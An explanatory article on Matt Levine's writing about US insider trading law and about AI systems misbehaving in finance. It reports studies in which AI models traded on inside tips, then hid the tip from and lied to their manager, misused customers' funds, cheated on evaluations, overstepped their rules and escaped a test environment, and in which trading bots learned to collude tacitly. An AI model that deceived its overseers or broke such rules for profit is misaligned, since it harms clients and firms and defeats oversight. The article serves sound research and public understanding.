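# Matt Levine on AI models behaving badly in finance, including insider trading

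## Who is Matt Levine, and how does he explain insider trading?

Matt Levine is an American financial columnist who writes *Money Stuff*, a weekday newsletter for Bloomberg Opinion. He writes mostly about mergers, bonds, crypto and fraud, but in recent years he has also covered artificial intelligence that handles money in ways its owners don't want. In *The Robots Will Insider Trade*, from November 2023, he discussed an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, acted on an inside tip.

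GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers prompts in words. Levine (2025), in *Robots Will Write the Macro Forecasts*, describes such a model as good at predicting text. A model becomes an AI agent when it is given tools and a goal, so that it can also place trades or send messages. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its makers or users did not want, such as trading on a secret after its employer has told it not to. Whether anyone has also committed insider trading is a separate question, and the US law on this is odder than most people expect.

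### From merger law to a newsletter

Levine studied classics at Harvard, taught high-school Latin for a year and went to Yale Law School. He clerked for a federal judge for a year, then joined Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York law firm, as a mergers lawyer. In July 2007 he moved to Goldman Sachs, where his desk sold companies derivatives on their own shares (contracts whose value depends on the share price), according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025). He left in 2011 to write for Dealbreaker, a Wall Street blog, and said in a 2021 interview with CAFE that the move cut his pay by a little under 90%. Bloomberg hired him in 2013, and his newsletter began around February 2015. It had more than 150,000 subscribers in 2021, according to CAFE, and 500,000 readers by 2025, according to Harvard Magazine.

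Levine learned to explain finance this way partly by working at the bank. He told Olunkwa, in *Matt Levine* (2026), that he would work on a complicated trade with mathematicians and tax people, then fly somewhere like Nebraska and explain it to a company's finance chief in three sentences. He now tends to open with a general principle and then bring in the news story. He also likes imaginary conversations. When lawyers for a New Jersey mall with a 14-story waterslide argued that the mall was not in operation, Levine wrote a dialogue in which an investor asks for a share of the profits and the company answers that, technically, it hasn't opened.

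Levine is not a reporter, and he told Harvard Magazine that he will never be the person who knows the most detail about litigation or finance. His columns on insider trading usually include some version of "not legal advice". His account is therefore worth checking against what lawyers write, and it agrees well with theirs on the main points.

### A crime that no statute names

Levine (2025) wrote in *The FBI Found Some Insider Betting*, "In the US, there is no specific statute prohibiting insider trading." A general law prohibits fraud in securities trades, and courts have for decades treated insider trading as one kind of fraud. Greene and Schmid similarly say in *Duty-Free Insider Trading?* that judges and regulators built the offence by interpreting a broad anti-fraud statute, much as judges build common law.

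The statute is section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, issued Rule 10b-5, which makes it unlawful to "employ any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with buying or selling a security. *Erosion of the Fiduciary Duty Requirement in Insider Trading Actions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) quotes both, and neither passage mentions insiders.

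An ordinary insider trade doesn't look much like fraud, because the trader buys shares from a stranger on an exchange and tells them nothing. Open Casebook's *Insider Trading* explains that courts dealt with this by inventing a duty to disclose. A trader who stays silent commits fraud by omission if they have that duty, but not otherwise, however much they know. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to impose the duty on everyone who has inside information.

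An insider trading case therefore requires material nonpublic information, meaning information that would matter to an investor's decision and is not yet out. The trader, or whoever tipped the trader, must also have broken a duty to somebody, and the trader must have had a guilty state of mind.

Employees of a public company owe the duty to its shareholders. Outsiders can also owe a duty to whoever confided in them. In Bloomberg's *You Can Insider Trade NFTs Now* (2025), Levine gives the examples of the spouse, golf buddy and therapist of an executive who mentions an upcoming deal. If the golf buddy buys shares because of it, the buddy has misused information shared in confidence, which lawyers call misappropriation. Posting the secret on social media would break the same confidence and might well lead to a lawsuit or a divorce, but it would not be insider trading.

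Someone who passes the secret to a person who will trade on it is a tipper, and the person who receives it is a tippee. Levine (2025), in *Not Everywhere Is Insider Trading*, invents a golf partner, a senior executive, who tells him during a round that her firm will announce a takeover of Anacott Steel at $15 a share and that he should buy some. He opens his brokerage app, changes his mind, closes it, and calls "you" instead. Two people are now down the chain from the executive, and the legal question is what each of them must have done or known to be liable.

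The Supreme Court gave its main answer in its 1983 *Dirks* decision, which Murdock, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, summarizes in a heading, "Tippee doesn't sin unless tipper sins." The tipper sins by giving away the secret for a personal benefit. A bribe counts, but whether something less than a bribe is enough has been in dispute ever since, and Levine followed the dispute in Bloomberg View's *Insider trading bitcoin and libor*. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, read the test strictly in *Newman* and threw out the convictions of two hedge fund managers. In 2017 the same court loosened the test, holding that an insider who makes a gift of information to someone she expects to trade on it can be guilty along with the trader.

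*Newman* also depended on what the last person in the chain knew. Analysts had talked to companies' investor relations staff, whose job was to talk to analysts, and then told their bosses which shares to buy. Levine told Abraham and Gold (2018), in *Money Stuff*, that prosecutors' theory was that the bosses must have known the information was too good. He was doubtful. The conduct looked to him like a series of interpretations and cues, and punishing it felt to some extent like making up the crime afterwards.

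Lawyers call the guilty state of mind scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or something close to it. Most courts also accept recklessness, which is roughly a refusal to notice the obvious. Suppose an investor tells a broker in January to buy 100 shares of Anacott every month, then hears about the takeover in June. The June purchase goes through while the investor knows the secret, but the secret did not cause it, and the investor had no fraud in mind when giving the order. In a 2026 complaint, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, used the usual language for a guilty trade, accusing a Google employee of "knowingly or recklessly" using confidential search data to bet on a prediction market, according to Best Law Firms' *Insider Trading Cases Flourish*. That suit rests on commodities law and not on Rule 10b-5, but the mental element is much the same, and it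 is awkward to apply when the trader is a program.

### "Not about fairness; it is about theft"

Levine (2026) wrote in *Insider Trading on War* that insider trading "is not about fairness; it is about theft." Investors are supposed to learn things that the rest of the market doesn't know, because that is how prices become accurate. Insider trading is wrong because the trader uses someone else's information without permission.

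For example, suppose Anacott Steel trades at $10 a share and an investment bank's client is about to bid $15. A banker on the deal quietly buys 10,000 shares for $100,000. When the bid is announced and the price rises to $15, the banker sells them for $150,000, making a $50,000 profit.

On the same morning, an analyst at an unconnected fund also buys 10,000 shares at $10. She has noticed that two other steel companies have just been through mergers, that the future bidder has raised a lot of cash, and that its chief executive keeps telling investors the company wants another mill. She concludes that Anacott is next, and she also makes $50,000.

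The people who sold to the banker and the people who sold to the analyst each gave up $5 a share to somebody better informed. If the law were about fairness to these sellers, it would be hard to explain why the banker might go to prison and the analyst might get a bonus. But the banker got the news from a client who expected it to stay secret, while the analyst took nothing from anybody and ran a real risk of being wrong.

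The client may also lose money. If the banker's buying pushes up Anacott's price and the client has to raise its bid by ten cents a share, it pays an extra $2 million for 20 million shares. Levine mentions this kind of harm in a footnote to Bloomberg's *Insider Trading on War* (2026) and adds that it is neither necessary nor common. The banker is guilty even if the client loses nothing. Law firms hold similar secrets. Robert (2026) reported in *Former Cravath employee charged with insider trading* that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn brought insider trading charges against a former employee of Cravath, Swaine & Moore in November 2026.

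Levine lists two exceptions to the maxim. The first is that a company may not exploit its shareholders by trading its own stock on secret news, which does look like a fairness rule. The second is for tender offers, which are bids made directly to shareholders for their shares. A separate SEC rule can forbid trading on news of a tender offer that leaked from either side, even if the trader owed no one a duty. If the bid for Anacott was a tender offer, the banker would have broken two rules, and the analyst still wouldn't have broken any.

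The maxim describes what courts do pretty well. Archegos, an investment firm, borrowed billions from banks to buy huge positions in a handful of stocks and collapsed in March 2021. Investors later brought insider trading claims against Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of its banks. The Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of those claims on September 16, 2025 (Ehrlich, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Paul Weiss Discusses Second Circuit Limit on Insider Trading Liability for Prime Brokers*). Levine (2025) headlined that day's newsletter *Insider Trading Is Not About Fairness*.

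The theft theory is less convincing as an explanation of why insider trading is wrong, and Levine has said so. His best example is Nathaniel Chastain, who chose which NFTs (digital collectibles) would appear on the homepage of the marketplace OpenSea. Chastain bought them just before they went up, sold them just after, and made about $57,000 on some 15 trades. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, the general federal offence of fraud by electronic means. In July 2025 the Second Circuit overturned the conviction, ruling that confidential information is property only if it has commercial value to the company that holds it. Levine found this strange, since Chastain had so obviously made money from the information. But OpenSea had never planned to use it that way, so it was hard to say what OpenSea had lost. Chastain profited at the expense of other traders, whom a theft rule does not protect.

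He wondered what the decision might do to cases of "shadow trading", in which an insider uses news about one company to trade in another whose price tends to move with it. The Anacott banker might leave Anacott alone and buy shares in a rival steelmaker, expecting investors to guess that it will be the next target. Has the banker stolen anything that the client was using? A judge who takes the property idea strictly might say no. (Chastain's case concerned wire fraud, so it does not settle the point for securities.)

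Levine also concedes that few people like the theft rule. There are decent arguments against it, since investors who fear trading against insiders may trade less, which makes prices worse. He replies that the US has a different rule for fairness, Regulation FD, which forbids companies from telling some investors material news before others. Regulators very rarely enforce Regulation FD.

### The Laws of Insider Trading

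Levine's best-known running joke is his "laws of insider trading," a set of rules for people who intend to ignore the law. Gwern, in *Why So Few Matt Levines?*, lists it among Levine's phrases that have become widely used. A 2023 blog post, *Hamas May Not Have Traded On Material Non-Public Information*, reprinted twelve of the laws. The first is "Don't do it." Others advise against texting about it, using your mother's account, and searching Google for how to avoid getting caught.

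In the second law, Levine tells would-be insider traders not to buy short-dated, out-of-the-money call options on a company that is about to be taken over. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. It is short-dated if it expires soon, and out of the money if the fixed price is above the current share price, so that using it today would be pointless.

Such an option is cheap because it usually expires worthless. Suppose Anacott trades at $10 and the right to buy a share at $12 within the next month costs ten cents. Then $10,000 buys options on 100,000 shares. If the $15 bid arrives in time, each option is worth $3, for a total of $300,000 and a gain of $290,000. The same $10,000 put into shares would have gained $5,000. If no bid arrives, the shares are still worth about $10,000 and the options are worth nothing. The options are a rather poor bet for almost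 anyone who doesn't know both the price and the month of the bid, so buying them stands out when the SEC looks back at who bought what before a merger. In a column carried by ThinkAdvisor (2014), Levine discussed a man accused of trading through a friend's account with a fake Yahoo address. He guessed that these options had given the man away, because "that's usually how it happens."

There is some evidence that people do it anyway. Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements*, found unusually heavy options trading before about 25% of takeovers, and the effect was larger for short-dated out-of-the-money calls. Levine had written about an earlier version of the study in ThinkAdvisor's *There might be a lot of insider trading* (2014), and he was amused but not convinced. He pointed out that 5% of randomly chosen periods would also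 look abnormal at the statistical threshold used. SAC Capital, a large hedge fund that did a good deal of insider trading, had mostly bought and sold stock. Perhaps traders were guessing well from public clues, and other traders were copying them.

The 2017 version partly addresses that objection. Augustin and colleagues judged that over half of the abnormal activity was unlikely to come from speculation, news and rumors, the deal's predictability or several other innocent sources. This makes the cynical reading more plausible than it was in 2014, though it doesn't prove that any particular trade was criminal.

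Levine used the second law again in *The Robots Will Insider Trade*, this time to judge how cunning an AI is. He supposed that a subtle, all-knowing AI would shadow trade instead of buying the options that human insiders get caught buying.

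## What did the AI trader do with an inside tip?

The experiment in *The Robots Will Insider Trade* came from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn published it in November 2023 as *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. Apollo calls deception strategic when a model tries to make someone believe something false because this serves a goal. For example, GPT-4 would be strategically deceiving its boss if it had read about a merger and denied having done so to protect a profitable trade, but not if it got the merger's date wrong by mistake.

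### From the tip to the lie

The researchers told GPT-4 that it was Alpha, an automated system managing a share portfolio for WhiteStone Inc. It could look up market data, ask an analysis tool for recommendations, buy and sell shares, and message people at the firm. The firm, its staff and the market existed only as text. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning and said nobody else would read it.

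They then put pressure on Alpha in three ways, according to Manabat's *Artificial Insider*. Alpha's manager emailed that the company was doing badly and needed better results. Alpha looked for promising low- and medium-risk trades and found none. Another employee wrote to predict a general market downturn in the next quarter.

A colleague then told Alpha about an unannounced merger and warned that management would not approve of trading on it. Hogg (2023) reports in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* that Alpha, in Apollo's demonstration video, at first rejected the trade as too risky. It then received a reminder that the announcement was only hours away and that a downturn could finish WhiteStone, along with the message "We're all counting on you." Alpha wrote that the danger of doing nothing "seems to outweigh the insider trading risk" and bought the shares.

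The AI trader reported each trade to its manager, Amy. In one run, while planning this report, GPT-4 wrote in its scratchpad, "I must mention only the public market data in my message." In the video, Alpha told Amy that it had relied on market information and internal discussion. When Amy then asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand, Alpha denied it.

Language models often make false statements, and it is usually hard to tell whether the model had the right answer available. In this case, GPT-4 had written down the true reason for the trade a few lines before it left that reason out of its report to Amy. According to Manabat, its reasoning usually also recognized that the trade was unethical and illegal.

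### How often it happened

The researchers ran the main scenario 300 times, according to *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. GPT-4 bought the tipped shares in about 75% of the runs, or roughly 225. It hid the tip from Amy in about 78% of those, or roughly 175. The researchers asked the direct question only in those runs, and GPT-4 denied having known in about 88% of them, or roughly 155. So in slightly more than half of the 300 runs, GPT-4 made the trade, hid the tip and then denied having known about it.

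GPT-4 continued the same story 300 times. The researchers had written Alpha's history in advance, including its earlier actions and the reasons for them. The endings could differ because a model picks its words partly at random. The 75% is a fairly precise measurement of what GPT-4 did with this story, but it is little evidence of what GPT-4 would have done with another one.

The team also changed the story to see what mattered. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

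| Version of the scenario | Traded on the tip | Hid the tip, among runs with a trade | Traded and hid it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| Instructions discourage illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| No pressure | 0% | n/a | 0% |

Discouraging illegal trades cut the share of all runs that ended in a hidden trade from 59% to 8%. The share of illegal trades that GPT-4 hid rose to 95%, which may look like greater dishonesty, but it made these trades against an explicit instruction, so it had more to hide. The 95% may also rest on very few cases. If the researchers ran this version 300 times too, 8% would be only 24 hidden trades.

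Removing a single email did almost as much as the instruction, which suggests the behavior depended heavily on the details of the story. The zero in the last row is less certain. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* reported that no version brought the rate of insider trading or deception down to 0%. That may have been true only of the versions that kept the pressure on, but the two accounts conflict.

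The researchers also varied the risk of getting caught. In *Chat Bankman-Fried?*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2025) list a low risk among the incentives that led the model to trade, and remark that this looks very human.

Hobbhahn told the BBC, in *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, that his team "had to look for it a little bit" and that models wouldn't act this way in most situations, which he found somewhat reassuring. He also said that the behavior was "not consistent or strategic in any sense" and was "more of an accident." This seems to conflict with the title of his paper and with Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), which called the behavior consistent. The most likely reading is that GPT-4 repeatedly lied for a reason within the scenario but had no wider plan to mislead anybody.

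Manabat adds that researchers designed the study to produce misbehavior, and that he knew of no real case in which a misaligned AI had committed insider trading. He also points out that the misconduct was easier to spot in the test than it would be in real life, because the researchers had planted the tip and knew which trade to look at. A compliance officer at a real firm would see a purchase of shares and a plausible explanation based on public data.

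### Was GPT-4 only playing a part?

The researchers gave GPT-4 a character to play, a struggling company and an inside tip. In a film about Wall Street, the character would probably trade on the tip. GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so maybe it was just continuing a familiar story.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take this objection seriously in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They work at Google DeepMind and wanted examples of deception to test a lie detector for AI on. They cite the Apollo study among those that put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, and argue that it is unclear whether a model in that position is trying to mislead anybody or following an instruction to play a role.

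Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Apollo never told GPT-4 to lie, but it did supply the role, the goal and the pressure, so Shkolnikov argues that the result can't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own.

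One reply is that this matters less to WhiteStone than to a philosopher. A firm that uses an AI agent also starts by giving it a role and a goal. If the agent then plays a trader who lies to the boss, the boss has still been lied to and the firm still owns the shares. Shkolnikov accepts that such deception can do harm, whatever its origin.

There is also some experimental evidence that more than a reflex is involved. Smith and colleagues use the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It might be trying to fool its owner, or it might have learned that whining opens doors. You can find out by watching what it does when the owner is plainly skeptical, since a dog that was trying to change the owner's mind should adapt.

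Shkolnikov ran a similar test on the trading scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In one version, Amy knew only what Alpha reported about the trade. In the other, she had already seen the message containing the tip, so a denial could not fool her. Shkolnikov asked whether nonpublic information had reached Alpha and measured how strongly each model favored the false answer before it chose one. Gemma's preference for the false answer was 33 percentage points higher when Amy had not seen the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

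So it mattered whether the lie could work, but the size of the effect varied a lot with the wording of the questions. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen with negatively framed ones.

Other results from the same study favor the acting explanation. Shkolnikov told the models to maximize returns in a setup where hiding the tip would lose money. A trader who cared only about returns would have disclosed it, but the instruction made both models slightly more inclined to conceal it, as if they were playing the sort of person who hides things. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory. Another test gave the models a goal and a motive for hiding the source, and in some runs also spelled out the tactic of crediting public analysis. Spelling it out raised the preference for concealment by a further 48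 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The motive alone did not reliably lead the models to conceal the source.

The evidence indicates that these models do more than recite a script, because they take account of what the other person knows. But nobody has shown that they bring a wish to deceive into the scenario. Shkolnikov tested two models, neither of them GPT-4, so the question remains open for the 2023 runs.

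### Spending the customers' money

The Apollo result was not easy to reproduce elsewhere. Claudia, in *Partial failure in replicating deceptive alignment*, tried to recreate it in a different context and pressed GPT-4 in various ways to reveal information that it had been told not to use. GPT-4 kept to the rule. (It was, however, happy to draft social media posts for a smear campaign about a financial scandal that nobody had mentioned.)

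About a year later, the same poster and a team from the Bank of Italy studied a different crime. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) asked twelve language models to play the chief executive of a financial firm and tested whether they would use customers' money to pay the company's debts. The scenario was based on FTX, a crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, used customer deposits to cover losses at his trading firm.

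The team didn't want the models to recognize the FTX case, which they had probably read about, so it made up a company called Naga that trades seashells. Naga has $300,000 in the bank. According to the prompt, all the money and seashells belong to the customers. The chief executive may use them only to fill customers' orders.

Models differed widely, and only a minority behaved ethically when the prompt didn't push them to. In a LessWrong discussion of *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a co-author said that GPT-4o misused customers' money in every baseline run. OpenAI's o1-preview was the only model that seemed to understand from the start that it owed the customers a duty.

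When the team asked GPT-4o in the abstract how a custodian might breach its duty, misappropriating customer funds was among its immediate answers, but it didn't apply this to the seashells. So ignorance of the law doesn't explain what it did. The authors suspect that most models treat breaking the law as one more downside to weigh against the benefits.

The results fit that hunch reasonably well. Most models misbehaved more when the prompt promised large profits and less when it described heavy penalties. But mentioning internal audits unexpectedly made most of them less careful. Biancotti and colleagues suggest that the models may have assumed auditors would check for profitability instead of legality.

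The team's work shows that financial misconduct in simulations was not limited to GPT-4 or to Apollo's scenario. But the team did not test whether the models would lie about the misconduct afterwards, as the second half of the Apollo experiment did.

### The same tip, with newer models

GPT-4's rates date from 2023, and some later models have done better on the original scenario. Henselmans, a researcher who has worked with the scenario, reports that Claude models did no insider trading.

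Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns that in its own searches for bad behavior, researchers often tailor a scenario to the model they are testing. Apollo built its scenario around GPT-4, so another model may score better only because nobody looked for a version that would make it misbehave.

The other problem is that the Apollo scenario is famous, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Henselmans describes the same problem with another published test, which checks whether a model follows instructions to dismiss animal welfare. Models behaved more or less perfectly on the published wording, but they no longer objected consistently when the researchers paraphrased it.

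The largest rerun of the trading scenario is *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026). It used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. These models are well behind the best current systems. The team combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs.

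Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. After trading, they hid the tip in 90.8% of their reports, and in 96.5% of those cases they kept lying when questioned. They traded less often than GPT-4, which did so 75% of the time, but lied at least as often once they had traded. The comparison is rough because the 35.4% is an average over many versions of the scenario, while GPT-4's 75% comes from one.

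The researchers then split Alpha's job among three agents. Maya gathered the information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena made the trade and reported to management. All three could see that the merger news was private, but the share of runs with an insider trade nearly doubled, to 68.2%. When the firm's survival was at stake, the share was 95.6%, compared with 41.5% for a single agent. Telling the agents to behave ethically didn't help much in that situation, since they still traded, hid the tip and kept up the lie in 80% of runs.

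Dividing the work mainly led to more trades and hardly changed how often a trade led to a lie. Elena may treat the tip differently when it comes as a colleague's recommendation, though the study doesn't establish this.

Onyame and colleagues also found that training can reduce lying. They trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading, and then had a small honest model correct the larger models' own answers word by word. Across all conditions, the share of team runs that ended in a sustained lie fell from 62% to 15%, which is presumably still too high for a bank.

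This study used a language model to judge what counted as a lie, so some verdicts may be wrong. The market was still simulated.

### Do the leading models still cheat?

Most of the recent evidence on the most capable models comes from outside finance. Apollo Research still tests new models before release, and its *Scheming research* reports low rates of covert deception for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026, similar to the rates for the two models before it. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. A low rate can also still mean many incidents when a model handles millions of tasks.

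Cheating is a broader category than lying. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute looked for cheating in its own evaluations, without prompting any model to cheat. An automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions. It may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

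The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes attempts to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. Some of the details resemble what GPT-4 wrote in its scratchpad. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action in a hacking exercise but carried it out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules and then made exceptions for itself.

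METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, collected cases of agents misbehaving in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of them, an agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone about it, which is roughly what Alpha did to Amy. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

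## What does Levine make of AI that misbehaves for money?

Levine wrote about the Apollo experiment in *The Robots Will Insider Trade* on November 29, 2023, and was struck by how ordinary GPT-4's behavior was. It had a boss, bad results and an insider tip, and it traded on the tip, as some people in that position do. He called this "a very human form of AI misalignment" and wrote that rogue AIs currently commit "straightforward white-collar crime when they are stressed at work." His later columns on AI and money also often compare the software to people, sometimes to crooks and sometimes to victims.

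### Claims and jokes in the 2023 column

Levine is plainly joking in parts of the column, such as when he says it would have been amazing if GPT-4 had privately reasoned that insider trading is a victimless crime that makes prices more efficient.

Levine's serious explanation for why Apollo chose insider trading is that a trading game with a tempting secret is fairly easy to write, while a situation in which a language model might murder you is hard to simulate realistically and safely. So the experiment gives no reason to think that models are more drawn to securities fraud than to other misconduct.

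Levine also thought the trade was crude, since GPT-4 bought stock in Linear Group, the company in the tip, instead of shadow trading, which means buying stock in a related company. A shadow trade makes less money but is harder to trace. If Linear Group jumps 40% when the merger is announced and its closest competitor rises 5%, $10,000 in the competitor makes $500 instead of $4,000. But an investigator who looks up everyone who bought Linear Group stock before the announcement won't find the insider's name.

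He admitted that he didn't know whether this would have worked in Apollo's simulated market, which is a good reason not to conclude much from the crude trade. A competitor's price would have reacted only if the researchers had written the market that way. (He also joked about call options, the classic giveaway, when GPT-4 had in fact bought plain shares.)

In *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the best-known joke from Levine's column. Levine imagines machines infinitely smarter than people that decide to insider trade, buy yachts and never bother to enslave humanity. Perhaps the pinnacle of evil, he wrote, is "some light securities fraud." AI misbehavior has evidently gone beyond securities fraud since then. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI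 was evaluating hacked their way out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Bankers under pressure

In the same column, Levine argues that many bank scandals happen because banks give employees incentives to make money and put them under a lot of pressure to do so, and making money is hard. Some employees then take too much risk or cheat customers, and a few report profits that don't exist. He adds in brackets that these employees are much like the insider trading AI.

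Wells Fargo's fake-accounts scandal had another cause, a badly chosen target. The bank wanted more revenue and more loyal customers, so it rewarded bankers for selling each customer extra products. Selling them was hard, so bankers opened millions of accounts without asking the customers. Most of these accounts earned the bank nothing. Levine gives a smaller example from mortgage lending. US law requires banks to ask applicants for their race and gender, but applicants may decline to answer, so a loan officer can skip the question and record that everyone declined.

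GPT-4's trade belongs with the ordinary scandals, because GPT-4 broke a rule to pursue the profits WhiteStone wanted. A model that cheats on a test is a closer AI counterpart to Wells Fargo. Its maker wants a model that can do the work but rewards a passing score, so the model finds a way to pass without doing the work.

The comparison with bankers explains much of the models' misbehavior. Levine sees pressure as a major cause, and GPT-4 made far fewer illegal trades without the email about poor results. The comparison is also useful to managers, who can change an agent's targets and instructions without knowing how a neural network works.

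The comparison with human traders is weaker on motives. A trader at SAC Capital who used inside information could hope for a bonus, and risked prison and the loss of a career. GPT-4 got no bonus from WhiteStone, and nobody has shown that it felt any stress. Banks control employees largely through self-interest, by deferring their pay or threatening to fire them, and it isn't clear that a model has anything comparable at stake. Most of the models the Bank of Italy team tested did respond to the threat of penalties, though mentioning audits tended to backfire.

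Scale also matters, because a bank that installs a model with a crooked trader's weakness may have that weakness at every desk rather than in one employee. Its competitors may have it too if they bought the same model.

Levine takes the comparison furthest in a joke about OpenAI, whose board had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost its own seats. In the joke, the directors had to shut Altman down because they thought that he was smarter than they were, that they couldn't fully control him and that they didn't understand how his mind worked. Levine says this is exactly the worry about misaligned AI.

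The economist Markus Brunnermeier argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that delegating to an AI agent is more than a modern version of the old problem of employers and employees. An employee may know things that the employer doesn't, but they share the same concepts, so the employee could explain them. An AI agent's way of deciding may not translate into human concepts at all, and then nobody can verify its aims.

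That objection doesn't fit the Apollo experiment very well, because GPT-4 wrote in plain English why it was hiding the tip. It better fits trading programs that don't use language.

### Trading bots that stop competing

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied programs of this kind in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their bots use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Goldstein (2026) explains that such a bot keeps a score for each action in each situation and blends every new result into that score. It mostly picks the action with the best score, but sometimes tries another to see what happens.

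The researchers put several of these bots in a simulated market and gave them private information about an asset's value. The other participants included traders who bought and sold at random and investors who paid little attention to information.

In a made-up example of the bots' dilemma, two bots know that Anacott Steel, now at $10, is worth $12. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the final price.

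| Shares bought | Final price | First bot's profit | Second bot's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 each | $11.00 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 7,500 by the first, 5,000 by the second | $11.25 | $5,625 | $3,750 |
| 7,500 each | $11.50 | $3,750 | $3,750 |

The bots make the most money combined if each buys 5,000 shares, but either could make an extra $625 by buying more. Competition normally pushes traders towards the last row. Dou and colleagues found that their bots instead learned to limit their trading, and kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

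In a quiet market, the bots did it by punishing overbuying. A bot can't see what the other one bought, but it can see the price. If Anacott reaches $11.25 when $11 was normal, both bots buy heavily for a while. The bot that overbought gained $625 once, but now makes $1,250 less in each round than it would have made by staying restrained. After enough of this, the bots stop overbuying. "No one will trade too aggressively relative to others," Dou told Knowledge at Wharton.

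Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. It works only if there is little random trading, because otherwise the price might have jumped for some other reason. It also requires many investors who don't respond to information.

In a noisy market, the bots reached the same result by learning badly. Suppose random buyers push Anacott to $12.50 on a day when a bot has bought 7,500 shares. The bot loses $3,750, gives large orders a lower score and avoids them, so it rarely gets the ordinary results that would correct for the bad luck. The effect of a lucky large order doesn't last, because the bot repeats the order and ordinary results soon bring the score back down. Small orders lose less on bad days, so the bots keep placing them. Eventually every bot trades timidly, and they all make more money.

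The paper calls this over-pruning bias. In an earlier version, Dou and colleagues called the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity." The bots don't have to be identical to collude, according to HKUST Business School Magazine, but it is easier when they are similar.

The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits* reports that this coordination harms other investors by making prices less accurate and trading thinner. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) adds that such algorithms can learn to manipulate prices.

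Levine responded to the study with the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox, according to Oninvest's *Collusion of robots*. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would then stop reflecting it. Prices in a working market therefore have to be slightly wrong, so that the people who do the research can make money.

This is a fair warning against treating every profit by an informed bot as a scandal. But Dou and colleagues measured profits above the competitive level, and informed traders in their model make some money under competition too. In the Anacott example, each bot already makes $3,750 in the last row, which may be plenty to pay for the research. By holding back, each makes another $1,250, and the price stops at $11 instead of $11.50. Oninvest also warns that prices set by colluding bots would stop reflecting anything, which is too strong,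 since even these two bots move Anacott's price halfway to its true value.

The columnist Aaron Brown objected to the whole idea. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) counted 322 variants of the word "collusion" in 44 pages. He pointed out that colluding means having a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was no "agreement, communication, or intent."

The disagreement is partly about the word "collusion." Dou and colleagues use it for profits that stay above the competitive level, however the traders got there. Whether that is illegal is a separate question. Brown's title also makes the larger claim that such behavior is normal. He has a good case for the noisy market, where the bots are all just trading cautiously. A newcomer that placed bigger orders could probably take some of their profit, and no bot would retaliate. His case is weaker for the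 quiet market, where the bots make competition unprofitable by giving up money for a while, which careful investors don't usually do.

The study neither shows nor claims that any of this happens on real exchanges. Oninvest cites an estimate by the research firm Coalition Greenwich that about 15% of traders at investment firms already use AI in trading, but that figure covers much more than bots like these.

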